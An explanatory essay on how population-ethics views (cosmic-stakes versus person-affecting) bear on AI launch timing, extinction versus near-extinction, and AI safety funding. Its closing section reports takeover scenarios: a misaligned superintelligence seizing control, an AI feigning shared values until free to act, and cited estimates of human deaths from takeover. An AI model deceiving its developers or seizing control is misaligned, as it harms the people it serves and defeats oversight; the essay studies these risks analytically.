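# Where cosmic-stakes and person-affecting views disagree about AI development

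## Two ways of counting who matters

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. It bears on advanced AI because such systems might kill everyone or might give people much longer lives. Much of the debate is between two positions. On the cosmic-stakes view, all possible future lives count, and human extinction would be bad mainly because it would prevent a vast future. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. The strictest person-affecting position, and the usual one in arguments about AI timing, is the existing-people view, which counts only the welfare of people alive now.

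The two ways of counting can give different answers to the same decision. Suppose a government has a finished superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field, and can deploy it now or wait ten years for a safer one. Assume, purely for illustration, that the launch risk, the probability that deployment kills everyone (often called p(doom)), is 10% now and 5% after the wait, and that a successful launch brings medicine good enough to end nearly all deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 620 million over ten years. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives 10^16 as a fairly conservative estimate of the number of future people.

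| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths during the wait | 0 | 620 million |
| Expected deaths from the launch | 800 million | 370 million |
| Expected deaths in total | 800 million | 990 million |
| Expected loss of future lives | 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 |

Waiting leads to 190 million more deaths among people alive now, but it saves 500 trillion future lives in expectation, more than two million for each extra death. The government should therefore launch if only people alive now count, and wait if everyone who could ever live counts. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the usual argument for delay as holding that the harms to people now alive are real but negligible compared with the future at stake.

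The existing-people view does not always favour speed, though. If the launch risk today were 20%, an immediate launch would cause 1.6 billion expected deaths, so waiting would be better under both views. With the other figures unchanged, the existing-people view starts to favour waiting at a launch risk of about 12%.

Counting deaths also ignores how much life each person loses. A 90-year-old who dies this year loses perhaps three years if medicine stays as it is, but centuries if rejuvenation was about to arrive. Bostrom's models therefore use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by how good it is. Ten years at half the normal quality count as five QALYs, the same as five years at normal quality.

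### The cosmic-stakes view

The cosmic-stakes view holds that welfare counts equally no matter who has it or when they live, that adding a good life to the world adds value, and that the number of lives still to come could be enormous.

Many people think a child born in 2150 will matter exactly as much as a child born today, yet see no loss if nobody is born in 2150. They accept the equality claim but reject the claim that adding good lives adds value. Total utilitarianism includes that second claim, since it defines the value of a population as the sum of its welfare. Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most* describes a principle of Derek Parfit's that also includes it. Parfit held that anyone's existence is in itself good if the life is worth living, and that the combined goodness of such lives has no upper limit.

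In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley gets 10^17 future lives by supposing that the Earth supports ten billion people per century for another billion years. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, cites one estimate of 625 quadrillion and another, which includes digital people, of well over 10^46. These estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, but the argument works even at the low end. If there would otherwise be 10^16 future people, raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 percentage points means an expected loss of a billion lives. That is why Greaves can treat so small an increase as roughly equivalent to an event that wipes out 10% of the population throughout the next century.

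Critics object to this same arithmetic. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, points out that total utilitarianism would require huge sacrifices from every living person to secure 10^40 future happy people, even if there would otherwise have been 10^20. Total utilitarianism also implies Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that for any population with wonderful lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. One can reject total utilitarianism and still think that extinction would forfeit something enormous, but then one needs another account of why extra good lives add so much.

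### The person-affecting family

Thornley traces many person-affecting views to the claims that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better for a person than not existing. The argument for the second claim is that if existing were better for Anna than not existing, then not existing would be worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Anna for anything to be worse for. Together, the two claims imply that creating a happy person does not in itself make an outcome better. Jan Narveson summarised this view by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people".

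Person-affecting views differ on whose welfare counts. On the existing-people view, which philosophers call presentism, only people alive at the time of choice count. An awkward consequence is that a child who will certainly be born next year, whatever anyone decides about AI, counts for nothing. Bostrom adopts this view in his 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

Necessitarianism fixes that by counting everyone who will exist whatever we choose. Actualism counts everyone who does or will in fact exist, which seems sensible except when our choice determines who those people are. *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2025) discusses an agent who must create either a miserable person or an even more miserable one. On the simplest form of actualism, whichever option the agent takes is wrong, and the other would have been permissible.

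Person-affecting views also differ on whether the misery of extra people counts. Symmetric views give the welfare of extra people no weight, even if their lives would be torture. Few can accept this, so many defenders of person-affecting views adopt the asymmetry, which holds that we have a moral reason not to create miserable people but no moral duty to create happy ones. Pummer illustrates it with two buttons. One would bring Eve into existence for 60 years of happiness, the other would bring Zeke into existence for 60 years of suffering, and neither affects anyone else. Pressing Zeke's button is clearly wrong, since Zeke would have a complaint, but not pressing Eve's wrongs nobody, because she would never exist to complain.

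The asymmetry is popular, but Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, call it surprisingly difficult to defend in theory. Karnofsky's dialogue shows one reason. Suppose survival gives humanity a 99% chance of a flourishing civilisation of 10^18 people and a 1% chance of an equally large dystopia. If future misery counts and future happiness does not, the expected result of survival is 10^16 terrible lives and no happiness that counts against them, so extinction looks better. Pummer avoids this conclusion by holding that the happiness in a possible life can *permit* us to create it despite the suffering it will contain, without ever *requiring* us to. It is debatable whether this view is principled or just convenient, but it does let someone accept the asymmetry without welcoming the end of humanity.

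All these positions disagree about a scenario of Thornley's, in which everyone now alive lives out a full life and a disaster ends humanity a century from now. On the cosmic-stakes view, this is a loss of about 10^17 lives. On the existing-people view, it is no loss, as long as nobody alive today is there to suffer it. A necessitarian regrets it only for the sake of later people who would have existed under any policy. Someone who holds the asymmetry without a device like Pummer's has to count the misery it prevents as a gain.

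### AI policy changes who is born

The timing of superintelligence would affect who exists in the future as well as how well they live. Changing the moment of conception by even a split second would probably produce a different person, because a different sperm or egg would be involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit's question about how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Superintelligence would presumably disrupt daily life at least as much as railways did. It would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After enough generations, two histories in which it was launched in different years would have no people in common.

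Suppose a hasty AI launch leaves the people of 2200 with decent lives, and a careful launch would have produced excellent ones. The hasty launch makes none of those people worse off, because a careful one would have led to different people being born instead. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the hasty launch did no harm to the future. Most people find that conclusion impossible to believe, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem.

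The non-identity problem does not affect the cosmic-stakes view, which holds that the better-off population is better no matter who is in it. It also adds little difficulty for the existing-people view, which already gives no weight to people who will live in 2200.

Necessitarianism seems to protect future generations, but it counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. If AI policy changes who is born, hardly anyone in 2200 will meet that condition, and over a long enough period the view becomes close to the existing-people view. The asymmetry does better because it rules out a future of misery. However, it gives no reason to avoid a future of lives that are worth living but much poorer than they could have been. Pummer partly addresses this by also counting the suffering within good lives. Someone with 60 happy years and six months of suffering still has a complaint about the six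 months, so we can have a duty to prefer the future with less suffering.

Other philosophers "widen" the person-affecting view by treating the badly-off person in one outcome and the well-off person in the other as counterparts, as if one individual could have had either life. Parfit widened it differently late in life. As Beard and Kaczmarek explain, he came to think that existence can be good for a person even though non-existence would not have been worse for them, and that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less. This solves the non-identity problem, but it also brings back the claim that adding good lives adds value. On that question, Parfit's "wide person-affecting" principle belongs with the cosmic-stakes view, despite its name. He left open how much the benefit of existing should weigh against benefits to people who exist anyway. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting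 views* (2024) argues that both narrow and wide versions have problems with non-identity cases. Narrow versions give implausible verdicts in some of these cases, and wide versions face difficulties in others.

### Caring that humanity continues

Many people who are unmoved by talk of 10^16 future lives would still hate to see humanity end, and their reaction may be coherent. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly, and that the difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. The cosmic-stakes explanation of why that matters is the number of good lives to come. A conservative explanation is that humanity is a valuable thing that already exists, and we should preserve it much as we should preserve a great cathedral.

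Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, ties concern for future generations to attachments people already have. Much of what we do, such as research or political reform, is valuable partly because others will come after us. We also love humanity and want the things we value, like music and friendship, to go on. Greaves, who reviewed the book, doubts that this adds independent reasons. If Scheffler means that our own lives go better when we expect successors, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give that benefit much weight when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. If he means that future people matter, she thinks the ordinary utilitarian account already covers it.

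The distinction is still useful for decisions about AI because these concerns scale differently. A population of ten billion satisfies the wish that humanity should continue just as well as a galaxy full of people does. If survival matters *to* people alive today, it belongs in the existing-people calculation as one more thing that can go well or badly for them, and its weight is limited. If humanity has value in itself, that value belongs to neither calculation. Some theorists accept neither kind of reason. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) argues that a contractualist, for whom wrongness depends on what we can justify to one another, can object to extinction only because of the pain, death and psychological trauma it brings to people who exist.

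### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of the last human. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives examples in which people survive. A nuclear war might permanently reduce humanity to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

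"Potential" is slippery, however. If it means the best future that remains possible, then a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling destroys no potential, because the best future is still possible. Greaves prefers to work with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event *C* is then an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E[V_C] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E[V_X])$$

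Here $E[V]$ is the expected value of the future before the event, $E[V_C]$ is its expected value if *C* happens, and $E[V_X]$ is its expected value if humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct. The fraction $\alpha$ is large; Greaves suggests 90% and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. For example, if the future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the future under the dictatorship is worth 5, then a 1% chance of full recovery gives an expected value of about 6. The loss is about 94, which passes either threshold.

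The definition measures events against extinction, and Greaves acknowledges that it therefore picks out terrible events only if early extinction is itself enormously bad. It is unclear whether person-affecting views imply that. Launch risk is narrower and avoids this difficulty, since it covers only launches that kill everyone. A launch that kills nobody but installs a permanent tyranny adds nothing to launch risk, although it may well be an existential catastrophe. On the existing-people view, such a tyranny is bad because of what it does to people now alive, and its continuation in later centuries does not count as a loss to anyone.

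### Where the views agree

Most of the disagreement between the two views disappears if superintelligence has no benefits. A launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and no prospect of longer or better lives if it succeeds, means 80 million expected deaths on the existing-people view. Using Bostrom's figure of 40 years for average remaining life, that is about 3.2 billion expected years of life lost. The cosmic-stakes view adds an expected loss of 10^14 future lives. Its total is more than a million times larger, but both views reject the launch. The only person who might disagree is someone who holds the asymmetry and simply adds up welfare, since killing everyone also prevents all future misery. To reject the launch, that person has to give future happiness some weight or accept a separate rule against killing.

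Opposition to reckless AI development does not depend on astronomical numbers of people. Karnofsky says he has "very mixed feelings" about treating an extra life as equal to a death prevented, but he is still convinced that AI risk is important. He thinks the danger is so large and so neglected that it would deserve attention even if estimates of how many people it might affect were much lower.

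## Extinction compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors

The two views disagree about how much worse extinction would be than near-extinction, a catastrophe that kills almost everyone but leaves survivors who might rebuild. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

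His reason was that the future could be very long. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second. A war that kills 99% of people might only interrupt that history near its start, whereas a war that kills everyone would prevent almost all of it.

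Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives figures for this comparison. He assumes that 10 billion people at a time would live on Earth for a billion years, a total of 10^19 years of human life. The 99% war cuts the population from 8 billion to 80 million, and recovery takes up to a thousand years. The table compares his figures with the count of life-years for people alive now, which uses Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years each.

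| | From peace to the 99% war | From the 99% war to the 100% war |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people alive now | 7.92 billion | 80 million |
| Years of life they lose | 317 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Years of life lost across all generations | just under 8 × 10^12 | more than 9 × 10^18 |

If all generations count, the second step is more than a million times bigger than the first. On the existing-people view, killing the last 1% adds about a hundredth of the harm, and probably less, because survivors of such a war would have worse lives and fewer years left than the assumed average of 40.

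The figures for existing people don't depend on any forecast beyond the war itself. Parfit's conclusion also depends on forecasts that the survivors would recover and that the future would be long and good, and on there being some reason to regret a future that never happens.

### Would survivors recover?

Let *q* be the share of the future's expected value that remains after a 99% catastrophe. If the survivors have a 70% chance of rebuilding everything and would otherwise achieve nothing, *q* is 0.7. For someone who counts all future lives, today's deaths are tiny compared with the value of the future, so the first step removes 1 − *q* of that value and the second removes *q*. Parfit's ranking is right if *q* exceeds one half. For the second step to be *very much* greater, *q* has to be close to 1. The second loss is nine times the first when *q* is 0.9, and 99 times the first when *q* is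 0.99.

Some history suggests that societies can recover from enormous losses. A review in The New York Review of Books of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, reports his example of the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's inhabitants. Europe had recovered by the sixteenth century. Ord also thinks a nuclear winter would probably not cause extinction, and that New Zealand would likely keep most of its technology and institutions. But the Black Death is weak evidence about a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, because such a loss may leave many places without the farmers, smiths and officials who would remain if half the population died.

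Even a full recovery would not restore the old odds. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, points out that a rebuilt civilisation would reach the stage at which it could destroy itself, and would then have to survive that stage with the easiest fuels and ores already gone. If the yearly risk of collapse is *ρ* and the dangerous stage lasts *N* years, the chance of getting through is

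$$(1-\rho)^N$$

Scarcer resources slow progress and so make *N* larger. Suppose the dangerous stage lasts 120 years, of which we have survived 80, and the yearly risk is 0.1%. Our chance of surviving the remaining 40 years is 96%. If progress is four times as slow the second time, the rebuilt civilisation has to survive 480 years, and its chance of doing so is 62%. If progress is sixteen times as slow, the chance is 15%. So even if rebuilding were certain, *q* would be about 0.65 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. In the second case, Parfit's ranking reverses, because the 99% catastrophe destroys more of the future than killing the survivors would.

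These multipliers are guesses, and Arepo says it is hard to estimate the right one even to within orders of magnitude. Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that survivors could salvage so much from our ruins that they might have as easy a time as we did. Arepo expects salvage to help only a little, partly because much of the metal would corrode away within perhaps 500 years. Arepo concedes that none of this matters if artificial general intelligence is about a decade away and will either kill everyone or solve our other problems. It does matter if the AI transition is slower or messier, and survivors of an AI catastrophe would eventually have to decide whether to build the same technology again.

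### Would the future be long?

Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, attacks the billion-year premise. Many people who think preventing extinction is astronomically valuable also think the risk of extinction is high, and he argues that these beliefs fit together badly. Suppose every century is worth *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*. If humanity reaches the next century, the expected value from then on is

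$$v + (1-r)v + (1-r)^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{r}$$

Cutting this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* raises the chance of reaching the next century by *fr*. If each century has value *v*, the benefit is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Even removing this century's risk completely is therefore worth no more than one century of human life. If the centuries' values instead rise as *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, the benefit is *fv*/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, that is at most five times the value of the present century.

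The same reasoning makes Parfit's second step smaller. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If that risk never fell, humanity could expect about six more centuries, compared with the ten million centuries in a billion years. A constant risk that high could even make the second step smaller than the first. Suppose rebuilding takes ten centuries in which little of value happens, and the risk stays at one in six throughout. The survivors then have only a 16% chance of completing it, so the 99% war destroys 84% of the expected future and killing the survivors destroys the other 16%. That result depends on the risk staying at one in six, and a society without nuclear weapons or biotechnology would probably face much less risk than ours does while it rebuilt.

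Parfit's enormous ratio holds if risk is high now but will become permanently low once humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks this "time of perils" hypothesis is unlikely. People who expect superintelligence have a particular reason to believe it because, as Bostrom argues, an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. Defending Parfit this way therefore relies partly on a forecast about AI.

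### Would the future be good?

Pettigrew argues that a long future could also be horrible, and that a cautious person might therefore prefer extinction. He assigns a value and a rough probability to each of four possibilities.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and wonderful | 10^19 | one in a million |
| Middling | 10^13 | nearly all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | one in a thousand |
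| Long and miserable | −10^19 | one in a billion |

If we simply multiply values by probabilities, the wonderful future counts a thousand times as much as the miserable one, and preventing extinction is clearly worthwhile. Pettigrew prefers a theory of Lara Buchak's called risk-weighted expected utility, which lets a cautious person give extra weight to bad outcomes. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of getting at least *u*ᵢ. The value of an option is then

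$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} R(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The function *R* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Pettigrew's result holds when *R*(*p*) = *p*ⁿ and *n* is above 1.5. When *n* is 1.5, a birdwatcher would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

With that attitude, the one-in-a-million chance of the wonderful future gets a weight of only one in a billion. The one-in-a-billion chance of the miserable future gets a weight of about 1.5 in a billion, so misery now outweighs bliss. Pettigrew then imagines a charity that works for a long happy future. It will sometimes make the future long but not happy, so he supposes that it adds one unit to the probability of the miserable future for every three it adds to the wonderful one. For the cautious donor, the added chance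 of misery matters more than 300 times as much as the added chance of bliss, so doing nothing is better than giving to this charity, and giving to one that works for a painless end to humanity is better still.

Pettigrew thinks the conclusion may apply even to donors who enjoy taking risks. If three of eight roped climbers want to turn back and the other five would risk serious injury to reach the summit, he thinks the leader should turn back. Likewise, he argues, someone who chooses on behalf of humanity should give extra weight to its more cautious members.

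Pettigrew's pro-extinction charity raises the chance of extinction by six in ten billion, and removes a fifth of the chance of the miserable future but only one five-thousandth of the chance of the wonderful one. If preventing extinction instead raised the chance of every surviving future by the same proportion, the cautious donor would want to prevent it, because nearly all the added probability would go to the middling future. On Pettigrew's figures, certain extinction is also far worse than carrying on as we are, and the miserable future would have to be several hundred times as likely as he supposes to reverse that. If the miserable and wonderful futures each have a one in a million chance, the cautious donor prefers certain extinction, while someone who multiplies values by probabilities still prefers survival. Risk aversion can therefore overturn Parfit's conclusion, but only for people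 who think permanent tyranny or misery is much more likely than Pettigrew estimates.

### Reasons that do not depend on numbers

Parfit noticed that one could reach his conclusion without adding up happiness. Some people see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care most about what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": science, art and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future, so extinction would be terrible because it would prevent them. This argument still assumes that the survivors would recover, but it does not assume vast populations or that creating happy people makes the world better. It also partly answers the worry about a miserable future, because, as Pettigrew concedes, great art would add value to a good future but its absence would not make a bad one worse.

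Other reasons appeal to our ties with people before and after us. Earlier generations worked and made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would go on, and by accepting the results we may have taken on a duty not to end it. Scheffler argues that much of what we do is valuable partly because others will follow us, which gives living people a stake in humanity's survival too. The reviewer of Ord's book complains that Ord leaves this out and never fully explains why humanity's disappearance should matter to us now. Pettigrew doubts that these reasons favour survival in all circumstances, because he thinks our ancestors wanted humanity to continue in a good way and that most people today want the same.

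These reasons do distinguish extinction from near-extinction, since 80 million people are enough to carry on a tradition. But on the existing-people view, the reasons would have to be very strong to make the second step bigger than the first, which kills 7.84 billion more people. To outweigh those extra deaths, each of the 8 billion people alive now would have to gain as much from humanity's survival as from 98% of their own remaining life. Probably few people care about humanity's survival that much. Someone who counts only existing people can therefore think extinction is especially sad and still agree with the majority about Parfit's question. Finneron-Burns's contractualist, who objects to extinction only because of what it does to people who exist, has even less reason to single out the deaths of the last 1%.

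### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) were the first to test Parfit's guess about majority opinion. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they presented the three outcomes to several groups, replacing the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowering the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. As a result, the step from no catastrophe to the smaller one involved only four times as many deaths as the step from there to extinction, rather than 99 times as many. Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last, about two-thirds to nine-tenths of each group, then said which step was bigger.

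The researchers varied the story. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third version added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the possibility of recovery if anyone survived. In a "utopia" version, humanity would recover if it survived and live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who thought the step to extinction was the bigger one.

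| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people answered as Parfit guessed, but their answers varied a lot between versions of the question. Among the public and the students, answers to every other version differed significantly from answers to the original, except for the sterilisation version in the US sample, which narrowly missed significance (*P* = 0.059). Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later. In a summary of the work, Schubert (2019) suggested that ordinary views about extinction may be "relatively unstable".

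The results do not show that most people hold the existing-people view. Someone who held it strictly would also pick the first step in the reminder and utopia versions, because those versions don't change who dies, but half the British participants picked the second step after only a reminder. The utopia version is weaker evidence for Parfit than it looks, because it tells people that humanity will recover and that the future will be wonderful, which are the premises that Arepo and Pettigrew question.

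People seem undecided about whether it is a loss when possible people never come into existence. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Overall, 78% of the sample called extinction bad, and those who said yes to the first question were somewhat more likely to do so.

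The US and Oxford samples were the team's own replications of the British study. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad, but not Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of its American and Chinese participants said it would be bad. The reasons the Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first is close to Parfit's ideal goods. Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning, the method behind the cosmic-stakes argument. The training did not raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction relative to healthcare, education and other current problems.

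### Choosing between two AI safety programmes

The disagreement about Parfit's steps affects which AI risks deserve funding. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. Programme A guards against the misuse of AI to engineer a pandemic that would kill 99% of people, and lowers the probability of such a pandemic by one percentage point. Programme B guards against an AI system that would kill everyone, and lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Assume that 10^16 future lives are at stake and that survivors either recover completely or achieve nothing.

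| Expected lives saved | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 79 million | 8 million |
| Future people, if the chance of recovery is 50% | 5 × 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Future people, if the chance of recovery is 90% | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Future people, if the chance of recovery is 99% | 10^12 | 10^13 |

On the existing-people view, A is about ten times better, whatever happens to the survivors' descendants. On the cosmic-stakes view, A protects the future only in cases where the survivors would not have recovered. B is a tenth as effective at reducing the probability of its catastrophe, so it is better only if the survivors' chance of recovery is above about 90%.

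That is a much higher threshold than the 50% that Parfit's ranking requires. Someone who thinks survivors have a 70% chance of recovering should agree with Parfit that the last 1% is the greater loss, but should still fund A. With the *q* of 0.65 from Arepo's milder example, A saves three and a half times as many future lives as B. People who accept the cosmic-stakes view can therefore disagree about the programmes because they disagree about the mines and metals available to survivors and their chances of industrialising again.

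The ten-to-one gap in effectiveness might not last, though. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers policymakers who divide a fixed budget between risks to save as many current lives as possible, with diminishing returns on each risk. They would keep moving money into A until an extra dollar saved equally many current lives in either programme. B would then reduce the probability of extinction almost as much per dollar as A reduced the probability of near-extinction, and the cosmic-stakes view would favour B if the chance of recovery were above 1%. So someone with cosmic-stakes values has more reason to focus on extinction if governments already handle lesser catastrophes well. If governments neglect those too, programmes like A may be better on both views.

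### A certain death for 97%, or a 97% chance that everyone dies

A dispute over a footnote in Bostrom's 2026 paper raises the same problem in a starker form. Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence would increase average life expectancy at any launch risk below 97%, assuming that success allows people to live for about 1,400 years. Bostrom adds in footnote 21 that the probability of doom can more generally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A reader objected that this makes two very different deals equivalent:

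- In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years.
- In the second, 97% of people, chosen at random, die for certain, and the other 3% live for 1,400 years.

Each person can expect 42 more years under either deal, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Yet almost everyone would find the second deal horrifying. The reader then argued that the first is even worse if we care at all about future generations, because the second leaves about 240 million people who can have children and carry on what we value. If both judgments are right, it is hard to see why anyone should accept the first deal.

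Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, developing AI raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. It leaves out how benefits are distributed and that extra years may matter less to someone who already has many, so the paper goes on to more complicated models. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were equally good or bad. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes.

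The reader answered that lower risks raise the same problem. If the launch risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's basic timing model gives a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. By the logic of footnote 21, launching then is equivalent to killing 32% of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance explains some of the horror at the second deal, but we can remove that distinction by supposing that the same company launches the same kind of system in both cases. The deals then differ only in whether the system has a 97% chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill a random 97% of people. The first deal treats everyone alike, which an egalitarian would count in its favour. The second leaves survivors, and if superintelligence makes their recovery nearly certain, it preserves about 33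 times as much of humanity's expected future as a 3% chance of survival does. Anyone who gives that future some weight should prefer the second deal, unless they care even more about equal outcomes. The two deals are equally good on a simple count of expected years of life for people alive now.

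## Futures in which humans survive without control or are replaced

A launch can go badly wrong without killing everyone. A misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might seize power and keep people alive, replace them with other minds, or leave them in conditions worse than death. The two views differ greatly on how good or bad some of these outcomes are, which affects how much risk of misalignment is acceptable under each.

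### Alive and comfortable under an AI

Suppose an AI takes permanent control, keeps everyone now alive in comfort, and provides medicine that lets them live for the 1,400 years Bostrom expects after a successful launch. On an existing-people view that counts only welfare, this could easily be better than never building superintelligence. Living under a ruler nobody can remove might make life worse, but people would have 1,400 years to live instead of the 40 they can expect now. Counting simply in quality-adjusted life years, they would lose out only if each year were less than a thirty-fifth as good as a year today. Someone who values self-government apart from welfare can reject that count, but would have to give self-government enormous weight.

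On the cosmic-stakes view, how much is lost when humans survive without control depends on what the AI does with the rest of the future. If the eight billion people alive now are the last, less than a millionth of Greaves's 10^16 future lives remain. If the AI lets people have children and the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, Thornley's 10^17 lives are still possible, and anyone who never expected humanity to leave the Earth has lost little. But anyone who hoped for the 10^46 lives in the larger estimate Karnofsky cites has still lost almost everything.

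An AI that controlled the future might still make good use of it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people would probably still disagree about values after long reflection, so "human values" cover a range. If an AI's values fall within that range, its rule is no worse in expectation than a future shaped by humans other than you. Grace also thinks training might get an AI's values close to ours. A well-known counterargument is that an AI whose goals left out boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write down human values from memory, while systems that learn from examples make smaller errors. Image generators, for example, hardly ever produce a face without a nose.

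Grace admits that this argument fails if an AI understands its situation and only pretends to share our values until it is free to act. An AI that seizes power against its developers' wishes seems especially likely to have pretended in this way. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that a takeover will happen than to expect a good future after one.

### How many people would a takeover kill?

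Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for us would kill us all. He says it would have uses for the energy in living things and in the sun, and we would freeze if it enclosed the sun to collect that energy. It would also have a reason to get rid of us early, because people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival. We couldn't rely on being useful to it, either. The horse population fell sharply after the car was invented, and most of the remaining horses are kept because some people like them.

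The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the post that the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover is more like 50% than 99%. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and we spend more than that on respecting gods we don't believe in or treating fictional characters well. Even a very weak preference for keeping us alive could therefore be enough for an AI to spare us. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences will probably be messy enough to include some concern for the civilisation that built it, though they could include a dislike of it instead.

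Christiano's main worry is conflict. An AI at war with other AIs may need to industrialise a few days faster than its rivals, even if the resulting damage to the Earth kills us. A relatively weak AI may also find that threatening or killing people is the easiest way to take over.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He considers three causes of death:

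- **Industrial expansion.** The AIs' factories and power plants might boil the oceans or consume the biosphere. Greenblatt expects this to kill about 30% of people on average, with a 15% chance of extinction.
- **The takeover itself.** If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
- **A wish to harm people.** He puts the chance that this kills many people at 8%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 4%.

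The first figure is low because sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would care enough to accept this, either because of their own preferences or because others, such as aliens they meet later, would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that this weak motive would still fail, perhaps because the AIs are impatient or locked in an industrial race. That leaves about a 70% chance that a weak motive is present and sufficient. Even then, the AIs might only keep people in a shelter while the oceans boil.

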